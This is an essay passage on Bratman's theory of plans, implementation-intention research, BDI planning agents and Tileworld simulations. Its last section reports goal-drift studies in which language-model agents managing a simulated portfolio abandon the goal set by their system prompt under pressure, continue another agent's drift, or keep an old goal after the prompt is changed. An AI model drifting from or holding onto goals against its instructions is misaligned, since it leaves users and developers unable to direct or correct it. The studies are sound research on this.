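Bratman's theory also allows for acting quickly when the moment comes. Marta didn't deliberate about whether to board the half past four bus when she saw it. But on his account, her plan had guided her until then through her *reasoning*, by leading her to consider means and rule out the shuttle. An automatic response can start without her checking whether it fits her other plans.

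If-then plans can cause mistakes when one thing looks like another. Bieleke and colleagues asked people to sort geometric figures by pressing keys. Some made an if-then plan to respond quickly to one particular figure, while the others had only the goal of responding quickly. The planners responded to that figure in 624 milliseconds, compared with 721 for the others. But when a similar figure required a different key, the planners were right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the others. This suggests that the planners weren't working out each time what their goal required.

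Wieber and colleagues describe people as deliberately handing control of their actions to cues in their surroundings. Marta arranges in advance for something other than her judgement to guide her, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The ropes would have held him whatever he wanted, but her plan should stop working if she no longer has the goal of stopping at one glass, so it is closer to a habit that she has chosen. If the plan works, she may ask for water before she has begun to reconsider her resolution, and Holton thinks she should avoid reconsidering it.

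### How large the effects are

Psychologists measure the benefit of if-then plans with a number called *d*, the difference in average results between people with a plan and people without one, in standard deviations. If *d* is 0, planning makes no difference on average. Suppose half the people without a plan reach some standard, such as exercising twice a week. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means about 74 per cent of people with a plan would reach it.

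That was the average Gollwitzer and Sheeran found in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), which combined 94 tests involving more than 8,000 people. Later estimates are smaller. In *The when and how of planning* (2025), Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found averages from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the overall average was 0.36 and the average for behaviour was 0.27.

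Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 52 results from 42 studies of 12,957 children. Their review is a registered report, meaning the journal assessed their methods before they had results. They found an average effect of 0.31 in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

| Analysis | Average effect | People with a plan who would reach a standard that 50 in 100 reach without one |
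|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 74 in 100 |
| 642 tests, 2024, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64 in 100 |
| The same analysis, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61 in 100 |
| The same analysis, all outcomes, after a correction for publication bias | 0.15 | 56 in 100 |
| 52 results from children, 2026 | 0.31 | 62 in 100 |
| The same analysis, without outliers | 0.18 | 57 in 100 |

Correcting for publication bias matters because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, but the size of the correction is uncertain. One method reduced the average in the 642 tests to 0.15, while another reduced it only to 0.35. For children, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.39. Removing the studies with the highest risk of bias raised the average for children to about 0.5, so poor study methods alone can't explain the effect. However, Breitwieser and Reinelt rated only two of the 52 results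 as having a low risk of bias.

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people were highly motivated, rehearsed their plans, and put them in the if-then form. Plans helped younger children more than older ones, and there was some evidence that they helped children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) more than other children. In the 1970s, before the term "implementation intention" existed, Walter Mischel and Charlotte Patterson ran experiments in which plans helped children aged four and five. People who have trouble controlling their attention or impulses may gain more because they need a prompt more.

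The 2006 analysis also found a very large effect, 1.28, in people after researchers had tried to wear out their self-control. This seemed to show that plans work even when willpower fails. But research on this kind of fatigue, called ego depletion, has since held up poorly, so it is hard to know how worn out these people were.

### Appointments, flu jabs, votes and gym visits

Some trials outside the laboratory have also found large effects. Sheeran and Orbell (2000) asked some women at a rural medical practice in England when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. According to medical records, 92 per cent of these women attended within three months, compared with 69 per cent of women who didn't make a plan. But the study included only 114 women, all of whom had returned a questionnaire, and most already wanted to attend.

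Larger trials have found much smaller effects. Milkman and colleagues (2011), in *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*, studied employees of a large firm that offered free flu vaccinations at work. All the employees received a letter with the times and places of the clinics, and 33.1 per cent of those who received only this information got vaccinated. Adding a prompt to write down a date and time raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points. A prompt to write down only the date raised it by 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance. On the scale in the table, an increase from 33.1 to 37.3 per cent is a *d* of about 0.11.

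*Do You Have a Voting Plan* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports a far larger trial, with 287,228 people, before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, and then what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to these calls and 42.9 per cent among those assigned to no call.

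The trial is better known for a larger figure, an increase of 4.1 percentage points among the people the callers reached. The two figures are consistent if the callers reached about 22 per cent of the people on their list, since 22 per cent of 4.1 is 0.9. The larger figure is an estimate of how much talking about voting plans might help a person who takes the call, but the smaller one is more useful to a campaign deciding whether to pay for the calls. A standard call encouraging people to vote had no significant effect, which suggests that the planning questions mattered.

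A later study, *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, nonetheless describes the finding as largely unreplicated. *Nudging Turnout* (Goldstein, Imai and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments during American and German elections in which merely asking people whether they intended to vote also increased turnout in some conditions.

Planning seems to help less with things people have to do repeatedly. Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, asked members of a private gym to choose the days and times they would come over the next two weeks. A comparison group wrote down when they had exercised in the previous two weeks. The trial had 877 participants, enough to estimate the effect precisely. The planners didn't go to the gym more often than the comparison group, though most participants thought planning was helpful.

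### Why the field trials find less

Selective publication probably explains some of the difference between these trials and the older averages. A small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so the small studies that journals publish tend to overestimate the effect. A trial with hundreds of thousands of voters can detect a small effect and is likely to attract attention whatever the result.

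Many studies also rely on people to report their own behaviour. Epton and Armitage (2017) gave 133 office workers a questionnaire about physical activity, and two months later those who had made if-then plans reported more activity. But people who have written down a plan to exercise may be reluctant to admit that they didn't. A review of planning and health by Presseau and colleagues found effects of 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured behaviour objectively, and 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported it themselves. The flu, voting and gym trials all used records instead of self-reports.

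A prompt also can't add much if people would have made a plan anyway. In the voting trial, the calls raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points among people they reached who were the only eligible voter in their household, but had no significant effect in households with several voters. According to The Psychologist, the researchers think people who live with other voters had probably already talked about when and where they would vote. Similarly, many gym members may already have had regular days for going.

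The comparison group in the flu trial already had much of the information needed for a plan. *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions* (Baskin, 2018) describes a separate experiment that tested different versions of an email to more than 30,000 employees. Adding a map of the vaccination centres increased vaccinations, but incentives and warnings about the harm of not getting vaccinated did not. People who want a vaccination may mainly need to know where to go, which they can learn without making an if-then plan.

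Other people may not care enough about the goal. The women who returned questionnaires about cervical screening mostly wanted to attend, while letters to a whole workforce also reach people who don't want a flu jab. Asking them what time they plan to have one won't change their minds. Also, no one makes sure that people who get the letters fill in the blank, whereas psychologists in a laboratory often have people repeat their plan until they know it by heart.

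The results also depend on what researchers measure. Laboratory studies often measure the planned response itself, such as pressing a key, while studies outside the laboratory may measure an outcome several steps removed from the response. Breitwieser and Reinelt give the example of a child who plans to eat an apple whenever she watches her favourite programme. If the programme is on only once a week, she can follow her plan perfectly and still eat hardly any more fruit. Most of the studies of children measured results within a day, so they provide little evidence about how long plans last.

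The setting itself may matter less than these differences. Breitwieser and Reinelt did not find significantly larger effects in laboratory studies of children than in field studies, but they had only 20 field results and could easily have missed a difference.

### Sticking to the wrong plan

If-then plans can make people notice one opportunity more easily but miss others. Parks-Stamm and colleagues asked 56 students to listen to a story and press a key for every five-letter word. All the students were told that two of the words would be "Laura" and "mouse", and some made if-then plans for these. On average, planners caught 21.4 occurrences of the two words, compared with 19.7 for the other students. But planners caught 10.6 occurrences of other five-letter words, compared with 12.4. The totals were nearly the same, at 32.0 for planners and 32.1 for the others.

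If Marta's plan covers only what to do when someone offers her wine, she may be slower to notice that she could leave the party early or put down her glass. Bratman's filter rules out options that conflict with a plan, but the students missed words that would have served their goal. Missing them is harder to defend as a sensible way to save time.

People may also notice an opportunity and still not take it. In an experiment by Häfner, participants expected to fill in a questionnaire at the end of the session. A staged computer crash then gave them five free minutes with the questionnaire in front of them. Only 34 per cent of those who had planned when to do it used the time, compared with 57 per cent of those who had only the goal. Almost all of them had noticed the opportunity, but 38 per cent thought the experimenter wouldn't want them to take it. Without these people, the difference disappeared.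 Planning here seems to have made people feel obliged to someone else, which wouldn't apply to a plan Marta made privately.

People with if-then plans may also keep following a bad plan. Jaudas and colleagues asked people to find the shortest way through mazes and told them that a green arrow would indicate a shortcut. The arrow was right only 30 per cent of the time. People who had planned to press a button as soon as they saw it were slower than the others to give up on it. When the experimenter told people plainly that they were failing, the difference disappeared. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer suggest that the planners had no occasion to reassess the plan because their response was automatic.

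People do give up if-then plans when the consequences become unpleasant enough. Legrand and colleagues had students pick either of two correct cards as quickly as possible. One card appeared earlier, so picking it was faster, but it had an unpleasant consequence. When the penalty was a burst of noise, students with a plan kept picking the early card about 70 per cent of the time, while the rate among students with only a goal fell from 74 to 60 per cent. When the card cost them money, the rate fell more among students with a plan, from 72 to 31 per cent, than among those with only a goal, from 60 to 39 per cent.

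Planning when to reconsider may be a better solution to rigidity than making more plans, because planning for several situations or adding a back-up can make each plan less effective. Henderson and colleagues asked some people to plan to change their strategy if they received disappointing feedback, and others to plan to think about how their strategy had been going. Both plans helped people abandon a failing strategy, but only those who had planned to think took account of signs that things were improving. In Bratman's terms, they had a policy about when to reconsider, but still used their judgement when they did.

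A plan can also specify a poor response. Bieleke and Wolff asked students to hold two linked rings apart for as long as they could. Those who planned to ignore the strain held out no longer than the others and felt more exhausted. Marta may therefore do better planning to ask for water than planning to ignore the wine, although plans to ignore spiders have helped people who fear them.

### Picturing the obstacle first

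To make a useful plan, Marta has to know what is likely to stop her. Mental contrasting, a technique developed by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, can help her work this out. She first pictures the outcome she wants, such as giving her talk with a clear head, and then the main obstacle to it, perhaps a host who keeps topping up her glass. She can then use the obstacle as the "if" in her plan.

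Oettingen and colleagues found that people who think only about a happy outcome tend to put in less effort. Also thinking about what stands in the way makes people more committed if they expect to succeed, and more inclined to postpone or drop the goal if they don't. Doing this first could make if-then plans more effective, since they work best when people are committed to the goal. It also lets people abandon an unrealistic goal before they plan how to pursue it.

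*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 comparisons from field studies with 15,907 participants. The average effect was 0.34, which fell to 0.24 after a correction for missing studies. The effect was larger when people worked with an experimenter (0.47) than when they followed written or online instructions (0.28).

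Kizilcec and Cohen's two trials in online courses included 13,909 of the participants, or 87 per cent, but the effects on completion were only 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues gave these trials much less than 87 per cent of the weight because they assumed that the technique works better in some settings than in others. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the average of 0.34 a poor guide to the effect of offering the exercise to all of a university's online students. Kizilcec and Cohen found that the exercise helped students in individualist cultures but not in collectivist ones.

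It is also unclear how much the if-then plan contributes. Wang and colleagues compared people who used both mental contrasting and if-then plans with people who used neither, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two techniques. For health goals, an analysis by Cross and Sheffield found the same average effect, 0.28, for the combination and for mental contrasting alone. Some individual studies, however, have found that the combination works better than either part.

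Researchers who study if-then plans usually supply the plan, but people who use mental contrasting normally write their own. They may choose an obstacle they can't overcome or a response that doesn't help. Children have this problem too. Only 14 of the studies that Breitwieser and Reinelt reviewed asked children to make their own plans. Two of those assessed the quality of the plans, and both found that only good plans helped.

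## Planning agents built on Bratman's theory

Marta can decide by habit whether news of a festival in Porto deserves an evening's thought, but a programmer has to give a planning agent an explicit test for which news to consider. Most planning programs in the 1980s had no such test. Bratman and colleagues describe these programs as working out a whole plan before acting, on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theorists took a list of options as given and asked only how to choose among them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack wanted a single design for an agent that could find means to its ends, weigh options and keep up with a changing world.

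Their 1988 design, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), outlines a BDI agent, a program whose design separates beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe these as the system's informational, motivational and deliberative states. A programmer can use the three terms for parts of a program without deciding whether a machine really believes or wants anything. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI program was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987.

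### How IRMA works

IRMA has four stores of information. They hold the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a plan library, which is a collection of recipes for producing particular effects. A recipe for reaching an airport by bus can stay in the library for years without the agent intending to go anywhere. The agent then repeats a cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives.
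2. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them. It can leave a gap open until the plan is about to fail for want of a means.
3. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when something in the surroundings changes, including ways of avoiding new threats.
4. A compatibility filter compares each option with the adopted plans and passes on those that fit.
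5. An override checks the same options against a list of conditions. If an option conflicts with a plan but meets one of the conditions, the override lets it through and reopens the intention it conflicts with.
6. Deliberation weighs the options that remain, using the agent's beliefs and desires, and adds the winner to its plans.
7. The agent carries out whatever its plans require now.

Marta's Sunday in Lisbon fits this pattern. Her plan to fly home had a gap, and means-end reasoning gave her the shuttle, the bus and the cab as ways to fill it. The filter removed the shuttle, and she chose the bus by deliberation.

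The filter has to work quickly. Bratman and colleagues suggest it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which takes little computation. They also accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

### Why the override must sometimes be wrong

The override must also be fast. Suppose 100 conflicting options turn up in a day, and deliberating about all of them would take 1,000 seconds, at 10 seconds each. If the override takes 1 second per option and lets 20 through, the total is 100 + 200 = 300 seconds. If it takes 9 seconds per option, the total is 900 + 200 = 1,100 seconds, and the agent would save time by deliberating about every option instead. In general, if deliberation takes *d* seconds per option and the override lets through a fraction *p* of the options, the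 override saves time only if checking an option takes less than (1 − *p*)*d* seconds.

To be right every time, the override would have to work out what deliberation would conclude and whether the conclusion would be worth the time, which is at least as much work as deliberating.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie assumes the picture tube has burnt out, plans to replace it and brings a new one.

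| What Rosie finds | What it does | Whether this pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Compares repair with replacement at length, and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because the thinking changed nothing |
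| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Ignores the spare | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Ignores the spare | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Ignores the spare | Yes, because the comparison would have displaced more important work |

A designer can reduce wasted deliberation only by risking more missed opportunities, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time on a tube that can't be repaired. If tubes hardly differ, it should ignore spares, even though it will occasionally miss a better one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, so that it reconsiders less often after too much fruitless deliberation and more often after too many missed opportunities.

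### Logics of commitment

Other researchers tried to define an agent's commitment precisely. In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how BDI agents should revise their intentions, Leask credits Cohen and Levesque (1990) with the first formal treatment. They used a logic of possible worlds, in which an agent believes something if it is true in every world that could be the actual one, as far as the agent can tell. They defined an intention as a goal that the agent has chosen, believes is possible and not yet achieved, and keeps until one of those beliefs changes.

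Cohen and Levesque called this commitment "fanatical". They also defined a "relativized" version, which attaches a reason to the goal and lets the agent drop the goal if the reason no longer holds. Suppose Marta plans to visit Lisbon because her sister lives there, and then her sister moves to Porto. If Marta's commitment were fanatical, she would still go, because the trip is still possible. If it depended on her sister being in Lisbon, she could give it up.

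Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intentions as basic states alongside beliefs and goals, and described three strategies for keeping them. Leask notes that two of these resemble Cohen and Levesque's forms of commitment.

| Commitment | When the agent may drop an intention |
|---|---|
| Blind (Rao and Georgeff) | It believes it has achieved it |
| Single-minded (Rao and Georgeff) or fanatical (Cohen and Levesque) | It believes it has achieved it, or that it can't |
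| Open-minded (Rao and Georgeff) or relativized (Cohen and Levesque) | Either of these, or it no longer has the goal or reason behind the intention |

Separating intentions from the strategies for keeping them helps answer an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a competent agent that intends something must eventually believe it has succeeded. But an agent could keep trying forever without succeeding or concluding that success was impossible. Singh thought the problem came from combining an account of what intentions are with a policy for revising them.

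Rao and Georgeff's logic also allows agents to foresee a side effect of their plans without intending it. If Marta plans to go to Lisbon and knows that the trip will use up her savings, it doesn't follow that she intends to use them up.

None of the conditions in the table covers the festival in Porto. Marta can still get to Lisbon and still wants to go, so even an open-minded agent in her position could keep its intention without reconsidering it. IRMA's override is for cases like this, where something better may have come up. The logics are also hard to turn into working programs. Leask describes a lasting gap between such theories and the simpler methods that programmers use. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, a 2024 conference paper, notes that researchers have paid less attention to revising intentions than to revising beliefs.

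### Filling holes in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built Tileworld to test how much commitment benefits an agent. It is a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block its way, and holes appear and disappear while it works. The grid is a simplified model of an office where a robot delivers messages.

Cariani describes two ways in which their agent could deliberate. It could simply choose the hole with the highest score, or it could calculate a "likely value" for each:

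likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)

The distance to each tile counts twice because the agent has to go to the tile and then push it back. Suppose a hole is worth 9 points and lies 3 steps away, and the two tiles it needs are 1 and 2 steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 9 ÷ (3 + 2 × (1 + 2)) = 9 ÷ 9 = 1.0. A 12-point hole 4 steps away, with tiles at 3 and 4 steps, has a likely value of 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67. An agent that compared only scores would choose the 12-point hole, while one that used likely values would choose the 9-point hole.

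Pollack and Ringuette's override compared only scores, reopening the agent's choice if the new hole's score exceeded the current hole's by more than a threshold. Suppose the agent is on its way to a 7-point hole when the 9-point hole appears. The difference is 2, so the agent deliberates if the threshold is 1 but carries on if it is 3. A sufficiently low negative threshold would make the agent deliberate about every new hole.

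This override can make the agent deliberate needlessly or miss a better option. If the 7-point hole is 1 step from the agent and needs one tile, which is 1 step from the hole, its likely value is 7 ÷ 3 = 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the agent stops to deliberate about the 9-point hole, then keeps its original plan. If the 7-point hole is instead 5 steps from the agent, its likely value falls to 7 ÷ 7 = 1.0. A 5-point hole then appears 1 step from the agent and needs one tile, which is 1 step from that hole, so its likely value is 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7. The agent should switch to the new hole but never considers it, because 5 is less than 7.

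### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. Their "cautious" agent reconsidered at every tick, their "bold" agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did best in slow worlds and cautious agents in very fast ones. Leask adds that agents usually did better if they dropped an intention as soon as it became impossible, and that reconsidering in response to certain changes in the world worked best.

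In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack returned to the original idea of a filter with an override and made Tileworld more demanding. Agents in the first version had little to deliberate about because they had only one kind of goal. She gave tiles and holes shapes, with extra points for matching them, and had agents buy fuel and build stockpiles. She then tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

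The most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at every rate of change, though at the slowest and fastest rates the difference could easily have been due to chance. Commitment helped most at intermediate rates. Pollack explains that in a slow world the agent has few new options to ignore and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think, but it also loses more by missing a good opportunity.

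She presents her results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but in her fast-changing worlds the least committed agents didn't do best. One likely reason is that her committed agents could still respond to exceptional options. Another is the time planning takes, which Schut and Wooldridge varied directly in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped the most, because it made a new plan before every move.

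Surprisingly, the bold agent also did better in slow worlds when planning took no time, although reconsidering then seems to have no downside. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it makes sense to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. Their agents always headed for the nearest hole, so a cautious agent may have switched to a slightly nearer one and left several others behind. If so, commitment made up for a short-sighted way of choosing holes, as well as saving time.

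### Putting a value on deliberation

Schut and Wooldridge also wanted an agent to work out for itself how committed to be. They borrowed an idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberating as one more action. Its value is the expected improvement from deliberating, minus what is lost by taking the time. The agent should deliberate if this value is greater than that of taking the next step of its plan.

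Working out that value exactly could take as long as deliberating, so they used a rough substitute. Their agent carries on if

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

and otherwise deliberates. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared. It carries on if its chosen hole is less than 10 ÷ 2 = 5 steps away. If it estimates that five have appeared, the limit falls to 2 steps, because one of the new holes is more likely to be close by.

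When planning took no time, this agent scored higher than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, the researchers told the agent how fast its world changed and kept that rate constant, whereas Marta doesn't know how often news about her weekend will arrive.

Schut and colleagues used the rule again in 2004, and Cariani criticises that version. The rule takes no account of how many points the holes are worth or where the new ones are. An agent at the edge of the grid is also more likely to stick to its plan, however good or bad its hole is, because the average distance is greater there. Cariani doubts that the rule estimates the value of deliberating. In practice, the agent is just responding to two noticeable features of its surroundings.

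### Better in one respect

Cariani thinks agents should respond to noticeable features, but wants a rule that works outside Tileworld. One possible rule is to reopen a question whenever a new option is much better overall. But judging how good an option is overall is most of the work of deliberation, so this check would save little effort. Reconsidering on a timer takes little computation but ignores what has changed. In Tileworld, for example, an agent heading for a 7-point hole can ignore a new 2-point hole, but perhaps not a new 9-point one.

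Cariani's own rule compares options one feature at a time, using only features that the agent can check at little or no cost. The agent reopens its choice if, for at least one such feature *i*,

*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current option) > *t*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and *t*ᵢ is a threshold for that feature. The rule compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next.

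Under this rule, the agent considers the nearby 5-point hole that it missed under Pollack and Ringuette's override. Suppose the threshold is 1 for points and 3 for steps. The new hole is worth 2 points less than the current one but is 4 steps nearer, so the agent reconsiders. Features can also reflect the agent's wider aims. If the agent needs one more point to reach a target of 100, it can count reaching the target as a feature, and so consider a nearby 1-point hole it would otherwise ignore.

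The more features an agent checks, the more false alarms it will have. If each of ten features independently had a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, about 65 per cent of worthless options would get through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The rule can also miss an option that is slightly better in every respect, since no single difference reaches its threshold. A designer could reduce false alarms by raising the thresholds, but the agent would then miss more options of this kind. Cariani calls for simulations that compare the rule with its rivals, which would show how much these mistakes matter.

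### From programs to people

Bratman's pragmatic defence of stable plans depends on the long-run effects of habits, which are hard to observe in people. Simulations can measure them over thousands of decisions. They show that an agent with limited time can do better by ignoring some options it would have preferred if it had considered them, which supports one of his central claims.

These results don't show how stable Marta's plans should be, because they depend on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes, and the researchers chose both. Pollack acknowledges that she gave up realism for control. To apply the results to people, someone would have to measure how often new information in ordinary life is worth acting on and how much time people lose by considering it.

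Tileworld also gives every achievement a score, so an agent can always compare its options. Sartre's young man has no such scores for comparing caring for his mother with fighting for his country, and he couldn't learn them from any number of trials. Simulations also don't settle whether he has a reason to persist for the sake of governing his own life. Bratman doubts that the best rule for a machine always suits a reflective person.

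The success of BDI programs does not show that human intentions are more than desires and beliefs, because, as Cariani points out, a designer can have good reason to give intentions a separate role whatever they ultimately consist of. Whether that role is worth having depends on the task. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. Cariani expects a filter to remain useful for open-ended tasks, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation, where an agent can't consider every option.

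## Plans and intentions in language-model agents

Language-model agents now take on the kind of open-ended task that Cariani had in mind. A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, in a loop so that it can act as well as write. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program keeps its intentions in a separate store and has rules for dropping them. A language-model agent may have neither, yet people rely on it to keep working towards one goal for hours.

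### Where the plan is

Suppose Marta asks an agent to book her weekend in Lisbon for under €400. Her request is added to a text that begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The model reads this text and writes the next step, such as a search for flights. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model uses the whole text to write the following step. After a few hundred steps, the text may be 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Marta's €400 limit is a single line near the top.

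The agent's plan may be in the text, if the model has written something like "flights first, then a room near the sister's flat". The program may also keep the plan in an external store, such as a task list, and either show it to the model or enforce it. The plan may also be in the model's internal states, which are the patterns of activity the network computes as it processes the text.

Internal states are the hardest to study, because a model's description of its own plan may be made up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model reported it. Models sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly. They also showed some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had read. An agent that could do this reliably might keep track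 of a plan it had never written down, but the ability found in the study was far from reliable.

Most researchers have therefore studied what agents do. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means they treat a system as a rational agent with goals because this helps to predict its behaviour, without making any claim about what happens inside the system.

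### Holding to a goal under pressure

Goal drift is an artificial agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. To measure it, Arike and colleagues had agents manage a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm. In the system prompt, they instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent could buy and sell stocks every simulated quarter. It also received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful competitors, all favouring the other goal. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal.

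The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when told to maximise profits. Adding to the prompt that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

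In a harder test, the agent had to make money first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and switch once the firm's assets passed a threshold. An agent that goes on making money after that has in effect turned a means into an end. Drift increased with the length of the money-making phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

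To test whether the agents drifted just because the instruction was now very far back in the text, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages sent to the agents but replaced the agents' replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. This suggests that agents drift partly because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

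If the explanation is right, some of the agents' steadfastness may have the same cause. An agent under pressure from the start can stay on course by repeating what it did last quarter, whereas the two-level plan requires it to stop doing so. Habit was also a rival explanation for why people carried on to the farther restaurant. Bratman's planner, by contrast, changes what she does when her plan requires it.

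### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading game with newer models and a prompt that stated the profit goal more explicitly. Under pressure alone, every model except the old GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over for ten quarters from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted for 30. In a separate test, each model continued its own record after the researchers rewrote the system prompt to give it the opposite goal. "With reasoning" in the table means the model works through the problem in writing before it acts.

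| Model | Pressure alone | After taking over the drifting record | After a new goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | No drift | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No drift | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No drift | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly switched |
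| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | No drift | Drifted further | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal in the last test.

An agent that resists pressure can therefore still fail to recover from a bad start. This matters because developers often have one agent continue another's work. But the drifting record came from a single simulation, and the results depended on the task. In a second game, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, despite pressure to go by medical need. There, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

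Some of the failures look more like neglecting the means than giving up the end. After the two-level version of the game, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget. Marta would be in a similar position if she sincerely told everyone that she was flying home on Sunday but stayed in the café.

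A tendency to obey the system prompt doesn't explain which models drift either. When the system prompt gave one goal and a user's message gave the opposite, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had ignored the stakeholders' emails.

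A model that has to continue a record of its own actions may infer its goal partly from that record. This resembles Ratoff's view of deciding as prediction, and the drifting agents show a danger in deciding this way. A model that relies mainly on its past conduct to identify its goal can mistake a series of errors for pursuit of that goal.

### A plan that the program enforces

One remedy is to keep the plan outside the text. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) describes an agent whose model can only submit proposals. Ordinary code accepts or rejects these and compiles a plan, which the acting part of the agent consults at each step, whatever the model is attending to. Arjmandi calls this plan a commitment store. It remains in place until the code changes it, so the code enforces the stability that Bratman thinks intentions have by nature.

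Arjmandi tested the store by removing it while the agent played an interactive game. At each step, the program compared the agent's action with what the plan required. The rate of plan abandonment was 0.00 with the store and 1.00 without it, meaning that without the store the agent departed from the plan at every scored step, including all 394 in one run. The agent acted on the wrong object equally often with and without the store.

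Arjmandi ran each version only three times, on one game, and one of the three runs without the store produced no plan to measure against. The measure also makes the result less surprising than it sounds. When the store was off, the program still worked out the plan that the full agent would have adopted but hid it from the agent, so the agent abandoned a plan it had never seen. The experiment does show that nothing else in the agent led it to the same choices.

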